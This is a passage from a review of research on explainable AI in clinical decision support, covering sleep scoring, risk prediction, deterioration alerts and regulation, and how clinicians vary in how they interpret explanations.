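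Doctors rated the explanations as useful overall, at 3.2 out of 4, and gave the lowest rating, 1.4, to explanations that showed past cases. Their ratings of each type did not correlate with how much they had looked at it. Fixations are also an imperfect measure of usefulness, since a doctor needs more of them to read three past cases than to read a short bar chart.

### Marking arousals in sleep recordings

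An arousal is a brief interruption of sleep that appears in the brain's electrical activity. To diagnose disorders such as sleep apnoea, trained scorers go through an overnight recording of brain waves, breathing, pulse and muscle activity, and mark where each arousal begins. The work resembles monitoring because scorers judge the same kind of event again and again, although they do it afterwards rather than at the bedside.

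For *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) recruited eight professional scorers, each with at least four years' experience in sleep diagnostics. Many others declined, mainly because they feared losing their jobs to AI or giving away their expertise, so those who took part may have been more open to AI than most. The eight worked from home, usually for about five and a half hours in total, and scored roughly the first three hours of each patient's sleep.

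The researchers varied whether the AI's suggestions came with an explanation and when scorers saw them. The explanation included a curve of the model's confidence, the threshold for a suggestion, and a feature attribution showing which signals had mattered. Scorers either saw the suggestions from the start or marked the recording alone first and then used the AI to check their work.

Accuracy was hard to define because the scorers agreed only slightly more than they would by chance (kappa was about 0.1). The researchers therefore used two standards. One was the marks made by clinic staff, which had also been used to train the AI. The other was a consensus calculated from those marks and the participants' own unaided marks.

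They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of marked arousals that are real) and recall (the share of real arousals that the scorer marked):

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

If a recording contains 120 arousals and a scorer marks 100, 60 of them real, the scorer has a precision of 0.60, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 score of 0.55.

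After checking their work with the AI, scorers improved from 0.42 to 0.56 by the clinic's standard, but their average by the consensus standard stayed at 0.57. They mostly added marks that the AI suggested and deleted very few of their own. Based on the individual results, each scorer gained an average of about 13 arousals that matched the consensus and 34 that did not. The AI moved the scorers towards the habits of the people who trained it, which is useful if a clinic wants consistent scoring but doesn't make the scoring more correct.

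These averages combine suggestions with and without explanations. The table separates them, using the clinic's standard.

| When scorers saw suggestions | Explanations | F1, scorer with AI | F1, AI alone | Scorer's F1 divided by AI's | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After scoring alone | Yes | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 66 min |
| After scoring alone | No | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 38 min |
| From the start | Yes | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 36 min |
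| From the start | No | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 18 min |

Kraft and colleagues report that explanations improved performance by about 30% when scorers used the AI as a check. That figure is based on the scorers' F1 divided by the AI's score, which was 0.90 with explanations and 0.69 without. The scorers' F1 was only about 13% higher with explanations, and the rest of the gain comes from dividing by a lower AI score. When scorers had the AI from the start, their F1 was lower with explanations, although the ratio was higher.

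The AI's score varied because each of the four conditions used a different patient's recording, which was the same for every scorer. Any difference between conditions could therefore come from the patient. Kraft and colleagues acknowledge that a high ratio is also ambiguous, because a scorer can achieve one just by staying close to the AI's suggestions. Scorers added more marks when the suggestions came with explanations, which fits the experiments in which explained advice was more persuasive whether or not it was right.

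Clinicians mostly use the number of arousals per hour rather than the position of each one. Scorers who used the AI as a check came closer to the clinic's count than those who had it from the start, and they undercounted less. This comparison of timing has the same weakness as the others, because the recordings differed. Explanations made no significant difference to the count.

Explanations roughly doubled the time spent. The protocol required scorers to engage with them, so they could add less time in normal work. Some scorers became about as fast with explanations as without. Six of the eight preferred to have the AI from the start, which was faster. One warned that this would be tempting for newcomers.

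Scorers liked the explanations much more than the accuracy results would suggest. They rated the explained AI 9.0 out of 10 for usefulness and the unexplained AI 7.4. Their trust in the explained AI averaged 8.8, slightly above their confidence in their own manual scoring, which averaged 8.4. All eight called the explanations completely understandable. Yet breathing and pulse signals ranked highest in the summary chart, even though the scoring rules require an arousal to be visible in the brain waves. One participant asked for more emphasis on brain waves, and another noticed that the AI had marked arousals while the patient was awake.

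One scorer's results show how trust in the AI can go wrong over a long session. This participant said the AI had marked 95% of arousals correctly, but had the lowest F1 score against the consensus standard, both alone and after checking with the AI. In a final session without explanations, the same person looked only at the places the AI had marked and finished in five minutes. The AI happened to do well on that recording, so the scorer's count was the most accurate in the group, and a clinic that tracked only speed and counts would not have noticed a problem.

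### Following a patient across many visits

Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, tested AICare, a system that predicts risk from a patient's records across visits. It estimates the chance of death within a year for people on long-term dialysis and the chance of premature birth for women expecting more than one baby.

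Clinicians could inspect four things on the screen:

- a curve of the patient's risk at each visit, with the test results that influenced it
- a searchable list of risk factors, in which selecting a factor added its history to the curve
- a written explanation and advice from a language model
- charts comparing the patient's test results with those of other patients

The importance of each factor comes from attention weights, numbers inside the network that control how much each input counts for a given patient at a given visit. A blood result can therefore matter little at one visit and a lot at the next. The weights run from 0 to 1 and don't show whether a factor raised or lowered the risk.

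Sixteen clinicians, including nurses, students and an intern, took part. Thirteen were in nephrology (kidney medicine) and three in obstetrics. Each judged five past cases with AICare and five with a plain summary of the same kind of data. The hospitals already had AICare in their daily systems, but the study took place in a quiet office with a researcher present.

| Measure | Participants | With AICare | Without | p-value |
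|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per case | 12 | 118 | 113 | 0.774 |
| Correct judgements of risk | 8 | 72.5% | 62.5% | 0.619 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 16 | 41.6 | 47.5 | 0.023 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 16 | 3.71 | 3.29 | 0.018 |

Clinicians found the work less demanding and felt more confident in their answers with explained predictions than with a plain summary, but they were not clearly more accurate or faster. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations, because the plain summary lacked predictions too. A risk curve without explanations might have reduced workload just as much.

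AICare scored 63.9 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, averaging 72 at a regional hospital and about 56 in the two departments of a leading national hospital. Several participants found the risk curve messy or overwhelming when it included multiple test results. Trust averaged 5.18 out of 7. The researchers didn't tell participants the patients' outcomes, so this score reflects how convincing the system seemed, not whether its predictions were correct.

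In interviews, clinicians described checking the factors against their medical knowledge. One doctor, who usually looked at albumin and potassium, said the system's emphasis on sodium and a hormone "opened up my thinking". Others trusted the system less after a closer look. A chief physician noticed that the written explanation named "digestive system disease" as a risk factor although the patient's record gave it a value of zero. The absence of a disease can influence a prediction, but a language model makes a serious error if it reports the disease as present.

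Zhu and colleagues conclude that senior clinicians tested AICare's reasoning, while junior clinicians used it to organise their own. They base this partly on screen recordings from nine seniors and three juniors. Seniors pointed at the risk curve to read values an average of 2.13 times, compared with 0.60 for juniors, and moved more often between past trends and current results. Juniors took 75 seconds per case with AICare and 111 without it, while seniors took 132 seconds with it and 114 without.

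The difference may have little to do with experience. The paper defines juniors as people with at most five years' experience, but all three juniors in the recordings came from the regional hospital, where only one participant fits that definition. The other two may be the hospital's two nurses, who each had 11 to 15 years' experience. If so, the comparison is largely between doctors and nurses, who need different things from a risk score in their jobs.

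The accuracy figures for these groups are even less certain. Juniors gave 11 correct answers out of 15 (73%) without AICare and 9 (60%) with it, while seniors improved from 14 to 20 out of 25 with it. These are too few answers to establish that the system helps seniors and harms juniors.

### Alerts on working wards

Most evidence from wards concerns the alert system as a whole. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* evaluated Stanford's alerts in 2021 and 2022 by comparing patients who just reached the alert threshold, a score of 65, with patients who just missed it. The two groups were much alike, but only the first triggered alerts. At the threshold, the alert system reduced the risk of a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points. The estimate was imprecise, with a 95%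 confidence interval from 0.8 to 20.1 points.

The benefit could come from the prediction or from the conversation and checklist that followed each alert. The comparison can't separate these, or show whether an explanation would add anything. The results from the children's intensive care unit also describe the alerts, not what staff did with an explanation. None of the studies described here establishes how often ward staff open an explanation, or whether doing so changes their response.

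Hospitals could easily count from their computer logs how often nurses open explanations, but comparing how often nurses respond to alerts with and without opening the explanation would be misleading. Nurses might open explanations mainly when an alert surprises them. Those alerts are more likely to be false, so nurses would respond to them less often even if the explanation had no effect.

A fair test would keep the model, threshold and response procedure the same, and randomly assign some wards to receive explanations with their alerts. Randomising wards would be better than randomising patients, because a nurse who saw explanations for half her patients might change how she treated the rest.

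Such a trial seems feasible if it measures responses to alerts. Suppose nurses reach the bedside within 15 minutes after 60% of alerts, and researchers want to detect a rise to 65%. By the usual calculation, they would need about 1,470 alerts in each group. Ten units with four alerts a day each would produce enough for both groups in about ten weeks. In practice the trial would need longer, since alerts on one ward tend to get similar responses, and it would need much longer to detect a change in deaths. Because more visits are not always better, it would also have to record whether the alerts were right.

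Some obstacles to using a system have nothing to do with its explanations. *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI* (2025) reviewed 22 studies of health professionals' views, most of which used interviews or similar methods. In one study, doctors in rural Chinese clinics saw many patients, were often interrupted and had little time to enter data. Their clinics also lacked some of the equipment and medicines that the system recommended.

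### How trust changes over weeks of use

The sleep, AICare and eye-tracking studies each measured trust or behaviour over a short period, so they can't show how either changes with regular use. Nagendran and colleagues expected that a dangerous first recommendation could damage doctors' confidence in the rest, so they made sure the first one each doctor saw was safe, which a hospital can't do for its staff.

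The first few alerts can, by chance, give nurses very different impressions of the same system. The children's intensive care unit had 0.21 alerts per patient-day. At that rate, a nurse who looks after two patients on 12-hour shifts gets about one alert every five shifts, or five alerts in eight weeks if she works three shifts a week. If one alert in five is correct, as in Stanford's validation study, the chance that all five of hers are false is 0.8⁵, or 33%. About a quarter of nurses would see two or more correct alerts in the same period. Some nurses would reasonably conclude that the system is useless and others that it is fairly good.

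*Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI* covers studies in which clinicians worried about alert fatigue and about inaccurate data causing false alarms. An explanation could help if it shows that an alert came from a mistyped respiratory rate, because the nurse then knows to check the entry and has less reason to ignore the next alert. But if most false alarms have no visible data error, reading the explanation each time only adds work.

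At Stanford's threshold, the system would give no alert for about four events in five. A nurse who notices these misses may trust the system less, but one who doesn't may start to treat silence as a sign that her patients are safe, much as the sleep scorer skipped every part of the recording that the AI had not marked. Explanations attached to alerts can't correct that mistake, because the nurse sees no explanation when the system misses an event.

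Staff also need to know what happened after an alert, but this is often hard to find out. A night nurse may go home before the blood tests come back, and successful treatment can make a correct alert look false. Without feedback, her trust may depend on whether the alerts agreed with her own judgement. A hospital could tell staff each month how many alerts were followed by deterioration, how many patients deteriorated without an alert, and how often treatment made it unclear whether an alert was correct.

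People may also use explanations less as they get used to a system, as Rahman and colleagues predicted. Kraft and colleagues saw scorers speed up after the first few explanations, and some appeared to consult them selectively. Selective use is sensible if scorers still open the explanation when something looks wrong. It becomes risky when the hospital updates the model or starts seeing different patients, because staff based their trust on the model's earlier performance.

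General surveys measure trust in AI tools broadly rather than in one system. Elsevier, a publisher that also sells clinical AI tools, surveyed 2,757 doctors and nurses in 118 countries between December 2025 and February 2026. According to Business Standard, only 37% called AI tools trustworthy, with 19% in the United States, 21% in the United Kingdom and 54% in Japan. Yet 49% used an AI tool for work, so some clinicians evidently use tools they would not call trustworthy.

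Many of those tools are very different from a deterioration alert. Among clinicians who used AI at work, 56% frequently or always used general tools such as ChatGPT, and 34% used tools made for clinical use that often. They rated the clinical tools more highly for reliability and safety. A hospital therefore can't use the 37% figure to predict how its nurses will respond to a new alert. Asked what would increase their confidence, 61% of respondents chose transparency, about the same as chose ease of use (64%) and safety (62%).

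### What the rules require

In the United States, software must meet four conditions in the FDA's current guidance, dated January 2026, to fall outside the definition of a medical device. One is that a clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that fails a condition is still legal, but the FDA can regulate it as a device.

A feature attribution chart doesn't automatically meet the condition. The guidance recommends that developers describe the method, its data and the validation results in plain language, and give the clinician relevant information about the patient, including missing or unexpected values. A chart that names three vital signs provides little of this. For deterioration alerts, the FDA's doubts about time-critical decisions are a further obstacle.

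Another of the four conditions excludes software that analyses medical images or signals from equipment such as an electrocardiograph. A system that highlights part of an X-ray or marks arousals in a sleep recording is therefore a device, however good its explanations are.

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for explanations and the people who use them. The Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside body's assessment before sale. Under Article 13, the developer must make such a system transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover its accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, features that help explain its output. The article doesn't require any particular kind of explanation, such as a SHAP chart, for each patient.

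Article 14, on human oversight, also requires that the people overseeing the system can ignore or override its output. Under Article 26, hospitals must assign this task to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Those conditions may not be enough. The sleep scorer who skipped the unmarked parts of a recording had years of experience, training on the system and full authority to reject its suggestions.

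These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amending law moved the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, and so to most of the systems described here.

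## Why clinicians read the same explanation differently

Two competent clinicians can draw different conclusions from the same chart, although under the European rules on human oversight a competent person is expected to interpret a system's output correctly. An explanation that improves one clinician's decisions can also make another's worse. Most studies report averages, which hide these differences.

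### Measuring differences between clinicians

Suppose ten clinicians estimate a quantity in days, first with a model's prediction alone and then with an explanation as well. The explanation reduces average error by 4 days for each of six clinicians and increases it by 3 days for each of the other four. The mean improvement is (6 × 4 − 4 × 3)/10 = 1.2 days. The mean would be the same if all ten had improved by 1.2 days, but then no clinician's estimates would have become less accurate.

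Comparing groups may not reveal that some clinicians get worse. If the ten are five nurses and five doctors, and three people in each group improve while two get worse, both groups improve by an average of 1.2 days, so comparing nurses with doctors would show no difference.

Researchers can look for individual differences with a statistical model that gives each person a separate starting level (a random intercept) and a separate effect of the explanation (a random slope). A nurse who tends to give high ratings has a high intercept. If an explanation lowers her ratings, her slope is negative, even if the average slope is positive.

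In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 participants, who may not have been clinicians, rated how well they understood charts with and without a written explanation from a language model. The text raised the average rating from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5, but its effect varied between participants with a standard deviation of 0.49, larger than the average gain of 0.35. If the effects follow a bell curve, the text lowered the ratings of about one person in four. People who started with low ratings gained most, perhaps partly because ratings already at 5 couldn't rise.

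A random slope is reliable only if each clinician judges enough cases, because anyone's performance varies from day to day. With few cases, a clinician who simply performed badly one day can appear to have been harmed by the explanations.

In *Visual explanations for polyp detection*, Hicks, Storås and colleagues (2024) asked 54 medical professionals in eight countries to choose between two explanations for each of ten images of the bowel, and measured how far they agreed. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among many raters, was 0.049, barely above chance. However, the intraclass correlation, another measure of agreement, was 0.794, which the researchers called fair.

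The intraclass correlation of 0.794 is for the average of all 54 answers, so another 54 similar people would probably produce similar averages. For a single rater it was only 0.067, so knowing one doctor's choices does little to help predict another's.

Kappa can be near zero even when most people want the same thing. If 80% of doctors chose the same type of explanation for every image, two random doctors would agree 68% of the time, but kappa would be about zero because that much agreement is expected by chance. Something similar may have happened here. When asked which type would be useful in practice, 30 of the 54 chose one, 3 chose the other, and 14 wanted both.

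### Ten clinicians estimating the age of a fetus

An experiment by Nicolson and colleagues at Oxford shows how much individual clinicians can differ. Nine sonographers and one junior obstetric doctor estimated gestational age (how far a pregnancy had progressed) from ultrasound images of the fetal head. Sonographers normally measure the head and compare the result with a growth chart, but here they had to judge by eye, which they are not trained to do.

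The model compares parts of the new image with parts of images from its training data and gives an age range of about two weeks. Its explanation displays the matching parts, with heatmaps, to show that the fetus looks like others of known age. The explanation is not post hoc, because these comparisons are part of the model's calculation. But it is incomplete, because the four comparisons displayed cover an average of 80% of the model's reasoning.

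Participants judged 65 images at each of three stages, with at least a day between stages. They worked alone at the first, saw the model's estimates at the second, and saw the estimates with explanations at the third.

| | Alone | With prediction | With prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Estimates within the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
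| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Confidence in own estimate (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | – | 3.30 | 3.00 |

The predictions clearly helped. Adding explanations reduced the error by another 1.4 days, but this was not statistically significant (p = 0.6). That test treated the stages as if different people had taken part in each. The 95% confidence interval based on each person's own change runs from about 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse, which still leaves the average effect uncertain. The model alone was off by 9.4 days, so participants would have done better by copying it.

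Explanations slightly raised clinicians' confidence (p = 0.014) but had no significant effect on trust or reliance. Some of the extra confidence may have come from doing the task for the third time.

Nicolson and colleagues also introduced a measure of appropriate reliance for numerical estimates. Moving towards the model's estimate counts as appropriate if it was closer to the truth than the participant's unaided estimate. If the true age is 200 days, a sonographer says 180 and the model says 190, she should move towards 190. If the model says 170, she should not. The size of the move doesn't affect the measure, so a shift of one day counts as much as a shift of ten. Appropriate reliance was 65.8% with predictions and 69.2% with explanations, but the difference was not significant. With explanations, participants ignored a better estimate nearly twice as often as they followed a worse one.

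The individual results varied much more than the averages suggest. With explanations, six participants improved and four got worse. The changes in error, from best to worst, were −7.1, −7.1, −5.9, −2.8, −1.1, −0.2, +0.4, +1.2, +4.4 and +4.6 days.

The smallest changes in error are probably noise. Two participants stayed within the model's range for every image at both stages, yet their errors changed by −1.1 and +0.4 days. By that rough standard, explanations clearly helped perhaps four people and harmed two. The experiment had no repeat of the second stage without explanations to measure how much each person's error varies anyway.

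The two participants who improved most differed in how much they agreed with the model. One agreed with it on 49% of images before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, and wrote that seeing which parts of the image the model used had improved their trust and understanding. The other agreed with it on only 29% before and 37% afterwards, but said the explanations suggested where to look. Of the two who got clearly worse, one went from 97% agreement to 69%. They wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought" and stopped revealing the model's predictions.

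### Personal characteristics

In the Oxford study, none of the characteristics recorded before the third stage, including age, experience and opinions of AI, significantly predicted who would benefit. But with ten people, only a correlation of about 0.63 or more would have been significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate influence. Rezaeian and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, did report that perceptions varied with age, gender and professional role among 28 people working in breast cancer care, but differences between such small subgroups could be due to chance.

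Background may also matter less than the task. In *Towards HCXAI*, Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez (2026) collected 41 questionnaires from health professionals and interviewed six. Participants trusted AI more for administrative tasks than for direct clinical decisions, regardless of their clinical experience, previous experience with AI or AI literacy. They ranked clinical validation and algorithmic bias above explainability as factors in their trust, but still wanted explanations to support their own judgement. Professionals interviewed for *The Challenges of AI Applications in Health Care* likewise treated accuracy and reliability as preconditions for trust. These questionnaire and interview answers can't show how someone would read a particular explanation.

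### Role and task

Nurses and physicians valued explanations differently in the deterioration survey by Brown and colleagues, and emergency doctors liked decision trees more than infectious disease doctors did in the study by Bergomi and colleagues. These differences make sense if clinicians read an explanation to work out what they can do next. For the 71-year-old man on the ward, a nurse may read "respiratory rate" as a reason to count his breaths, while a surgeon may read it as a possible sign of a bowel leak.

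How clinicians judge explainability can depend on the task as well as their job. In *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, 68 clinicians each judged one of three scenarios involving AI. They rated explainability 3.92 on average in a triage scenario and about 4.5 in the other two. Trustworthiness ratings did not differ significantly between the scenarios, but with 68 people the comparison could reliably detect only large differences.

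Role can't explain most of the variation in the Oxford study. Nine of the ten participants had the same job title and did the same task, but their results still ranged from much better to much worse.

### Expertise

Explanations may help people more when they know less about the task. Gaube and colleagues tested this in 2023 by giving physicians correct advice before they diagnosed chest X-rays. For some physicians, the advice came with marks on the X-ray. The marks made doctors in internal and emergency medicine more accurate but made no significant difference to radiologists, who presumably needed less help to find the abnormality.

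Because the advice was always correct, the experiment can't show whether less specialised doctors were better at judging it or just more likely to follow it. Doctors who said they knew more about AI also tended to do better. But radiologists rated their own AI knowledge higher than other doctors rated theirs, so the link may partly reflect radiologists' skill with X-rays.

Expertise can also affect how useful people find a system before they see any explanation. Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, tested CORONET, a tool that recommends whether to admit patients who have both cancer and COVID-19. Among the 23 participants, those who knew less about managing such patients tended to find its unexplained score more helpful (a correlation of −0.48). If novices already rate a system highly without an explanation,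 their high ratings of the explained version may have little to do with the explanation.

Years of practice only roughly indicate a clinician's expertise on a particular task. Nicolson and colleagues cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which the effect of AI predictions varied widely between clinicians, and experience did not clearly predict who would benefit. A sonographer with 15 years' experience has probably measured thousands of fetal heads, but may never have judged a fetus's age just by looking.

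### Prior beliefs

Two clinicians reading the same chart may each notice the bars that fit the diagnosis they suspect, such as pneumonia or heart failure, and overlook the rest. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that supports what one already believes.

Wysocki and colleagues looked for it in how long participants took to judge ten invented patients. For the first five, CORONET showed a recommendation and a score. For the other five, it also showed a SHAP bar chart and a plot comparing the patient with earlier patients.

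| Median time per patient | Participant agreed with the tool | Participant disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 48 seconds | 61 seconds |
| Score and explanation | 38 seconds | 84 seconds |

Participants who agreed with the tool decided faster when they had an explanation (p = 0.04). This would fit confirmation bias if they stopped looking once the chart supported their view. But the explained cases always came second, so practice may also have made them faster. Agreeing quickly is also reasonable when a patient is straightforward. Decision times don't show what participants believed before they saw the recommendation, so they are only indirect evidence of confirmation bias.

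The explained version seemed more helpful for making safe decisions to 26% of participants and less helpful to another 26%. It was more reassuring to 22% and less reassuring to 35%. Wysocki and colleagues suggest that some participants may have found reasons on the chart that conflicted with their own assessment. A doctor who reached the right decision for one reason could feel less sure after the chart showed a different reason for the same decision.

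The belief can also come from the AI system. In *Doctors vs. algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians saw patients whom an AI system had classified by type, along with evidence about how well a treatment worked. The treatment worked equally well for both types in one experiment and for neither in the other, where the physicians failed to recognise that it was useless. They generally trusted the classification and struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted it. The experiments tested a classification rather than an explanation, but a clinician who sees an alert before examining the patient could make the same mistake.

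Clinicians' general attitudes to AI may affect their response before they read the details. *Why Clinicians Still Trust Humans Over (Gen)AI Systems* (Spatscheck, Airich and Wirsing, 2026) reports preliminary results in which clinicians rated identical advice as more trustworthy and competent when it was attributed to another clinician rather than to AI. They rated rule-based and generative AI similarly, and signs of confidence made no difference. In Gaube's experiment, telling doctors that advice came from an AI system or a human radiologist did not significantly change their accuracy, so people may still use advice from a source they distrust.

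### Familiarity with charts and AI

None of the Oxford participants had used heatmaps to analyse images before, and some found them hard to interpret. One complained that the boxes were often unrelated to the test image, because they sometimes marked the back of the skull and sometimes the forehead. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that comparing images by eye clashed with the participants' habit of measuring anatomical landmarks, but they couldn't test this because they didn't measure mental effort.

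The bowel study used two types of explanation. The first was a Grad-CAM heatmap, coloured from blue for the least important areas to red for the most important. Some respondents called it intuitive, and one had seen similar pictures in other kinds of examination. The second used SHAP to colour patches of the image by whether they supported or opposed the prediction. Many found this confusing, although one wrote that "after a while you get a hang of it". Preferences measured on first use may therefore partly reflect which kinds of pictures doctors have seen before.

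Readers also bring their own colour conventions. One respondent wanted red for disease and green for healthy tissue, but the colours on the SHAP image showed whether a patch supported the model's prediction. If the model predicts "no polyp", a patch that supports the prediction is evidence of health, but someone using the respondent's scheme would read its colour as disease.

Some people want less to read. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tested a prototype for planning shifts rather than treating patients. Eleven participants found the explanations useful, and five said they were more willing to act on the advice. Three complained of too much information, and one preferred the version without explanations. This is a disagreement about effort, since someone can understand a paragraph and still not want to read it during a busy shift.

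### Mistaking what the explanation is about

Clinicians can also disagree because they have different ideas of what an explanation is meant to show. The model in the bowel study classified images by whether they contained a polyp, a growth that can become cancerous, and didn't have to outline it. Several doctors still read the red area of the Grad-CAM heatmap as an attempt to mark the polyp.

One doctor praised the heatmap because the red part was "mostly in the same spot as the lesion". Another said the colour missed the polyp and doubted that the program could identify one. Hicks and colleagues note that the explanation was meant to show why the model made its prediction, not to detect the polyp. They suggest that doctors preferred Grad-CAM for fairly superficial reasons.

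The second doctor's doubt may still have been justified. Some images in the dataset have a green box in the lower left corner that shows the position of the endoscope. If a model had learned to use that box, a faithful heatmap would colour the corner and miss the polyp. A doctor who expected the heatmap to outline the polyp would think the heatmap was bad, while one who understood that it shows what the model used would conclude that the model was at fault. Both would give the heatmap a low rating, so researchers would need to ask a follow-up question to find out which doctor had understood it.

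The model's predictions for two of the ten images were confident but wrong. When an image has no polyp, a reader who expects the red area to outline one may search for a growth that isn't there.

CORONET's users faced a similar problem. The tool estimates the severity of COVID-19, but the participants had to decide whether a patient with cancer should go home. Two of the ten patients needed admission for complications of cancer treatment that the tool didn't consider, and it wrongly recommended discharge for both. Fifteen of the 23 participants followed the wrong recommendation that came without an explanation, and 11 followed the one that came with an explanation. The two recommendations were for different patients, so these numbers don't show that the explanation helped. A chart of COVID-19 risk factors can accurately explain the tool's estimate without showing that the patient needs admission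 for another reason.

### Local practice

*Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, 2026) looks for the differences in how people work as well as in what they know. Published in November 2026, it reanalyses interviews held in the Netherlands in 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts. The original study examined what information people needed about clinical AI, while the reanalysis examines how they decide which knowledge is relevant and who is responsible.

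The clinicians mostly wanted to know how to act on an output within their existing work, while the AI experts stressed technical characteristics and performance figures. Some clinicians experimented with systems to get a practical sense of them. Clinicians largely left questions of trust and accountability to their institutions, but reported limited legal and organisational support for dealing with uncertainty or errors.

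A nurse whose ward requires her to call a doctor after every alert may read the chart to prepare for the call. If the ward lets her decide whether to call, she may read the same chart to judge whether she can safely wait. She also has reason to take a weak explanation seriously if her hospital would blame her for ignoring a correct alert.

The Dutch interviews make this account plausible, but they can't show how much local practice matters compared with expertise or prior belief. The sixteen participants described their work, and nobody measured how staff in different hospitals read the same explanation. A stronger test would give the same cases and charts to nurses with similar experience in hospitals with different alert policies.

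### Adapting explanations to their readers

The simplest remedy for a developer to build is a separate explanation for each role. The ventilation project described by Jung came close with its optional second level of detail, but it collected opinions rather than testing decisions. Nicolson and colleagues cite experiments in which matching the assertiveness of a system's advice to the user's experience reduced errors or saved time. These results are encouraging, but changing how assertive the advice is doesn't help someone who misreads a heatmap. In the Oxford study, role-specific explanations would have given all nine sonographers the same version.

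Letting clinicians switch explanations on or off would allow for differences between people in the same role. The Oxford results give this some support, because participants who said the explanations had helped them tended to have improved (a correlation of −0.74 between helpfulness and change in error). If the four who got worse had kept the plain predictions and their earlier accuracy, mean error would have fallen by 2.4 days instead of 1.4. But nobody would know in advance who would get worse, and some of the changes were probably chance. Personal preference also isn't a dependable guide. The participant whose error increased most had called the explanations "interesting", and in the study of intensive care doctors by Nagendran and colleagues, ratings of usefulness did not match where doctors looked.

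A layered screen, which shows a short explanation first and more on request, suits clinicians who want different amounts of detail. Researchers have tried it in prototypes, and clinicians generally like it. But it doesn't help a doctor who opens the heatmap and expects it to outline the polyp. A heading such as "areas that influenced the prediction; may not mark the polyp" would address that mistake more directly.

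Training has had mixed results. Hicks and colleagues introduced both types of explanation before their survey, and Nicolson and colleagues supplied written instructions and demonstration videos, but some participants in each study remained confused. In the heart failure interviews, a short spoken clarification usually resolved doubts about SHAP values. A person can respond to a clinician's particular misunderstanding, which a video can't. Trainers could also show clinicians a few cases where the prediction is right but the heatmap shows a bad reason for it, and ask what they would conclude. Their answers would show whether they understood what the heatmap is for.

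Nicolson and colleagues question whether personalisation should be the main aim, since different reactions may mean that an explanation is poorly designed. They suggest looking for formats that most clinicians interpret in the same way, for example by linking explanations to diagnostic guidelines, and having regulators assess how well explanations support different kinds of users. But consistency isn't enough, because a format could lead everyone to make the same mistake.

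Tailoring explanations to what a clinician already believes carries the greatest risk. For the man on the ward, a SHAP chart can put either lactate or respiratory rate first, depending on the reference value. Suppose a system learns that one doctor prefers charts that put lactate first and another prefers respiratory rate first. Each would see a faithful chart that supported their suspicion. If they then discussed the patient, each might cite the system as independent support, without knowing that it had set the reference value to match their preference.

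A developer could avoid this by changing only the presentation. A nurse might see the normal range and a short sentence, while a doctor sees the full chart, but both would get the same attributions, reference value and warnings about missing data. The developer could also label the version on each screen so that colleagues can compare them.

A trial of such a system would need to randomly assign clinicians to tailored or standard explanations and include cases where the model is wrong. It would also need to test each clinician repeatedly under both conditions. Otherwise, the researchers could mistake a temporary dip in one clinician's performance for a lasting difference between two clinicians.
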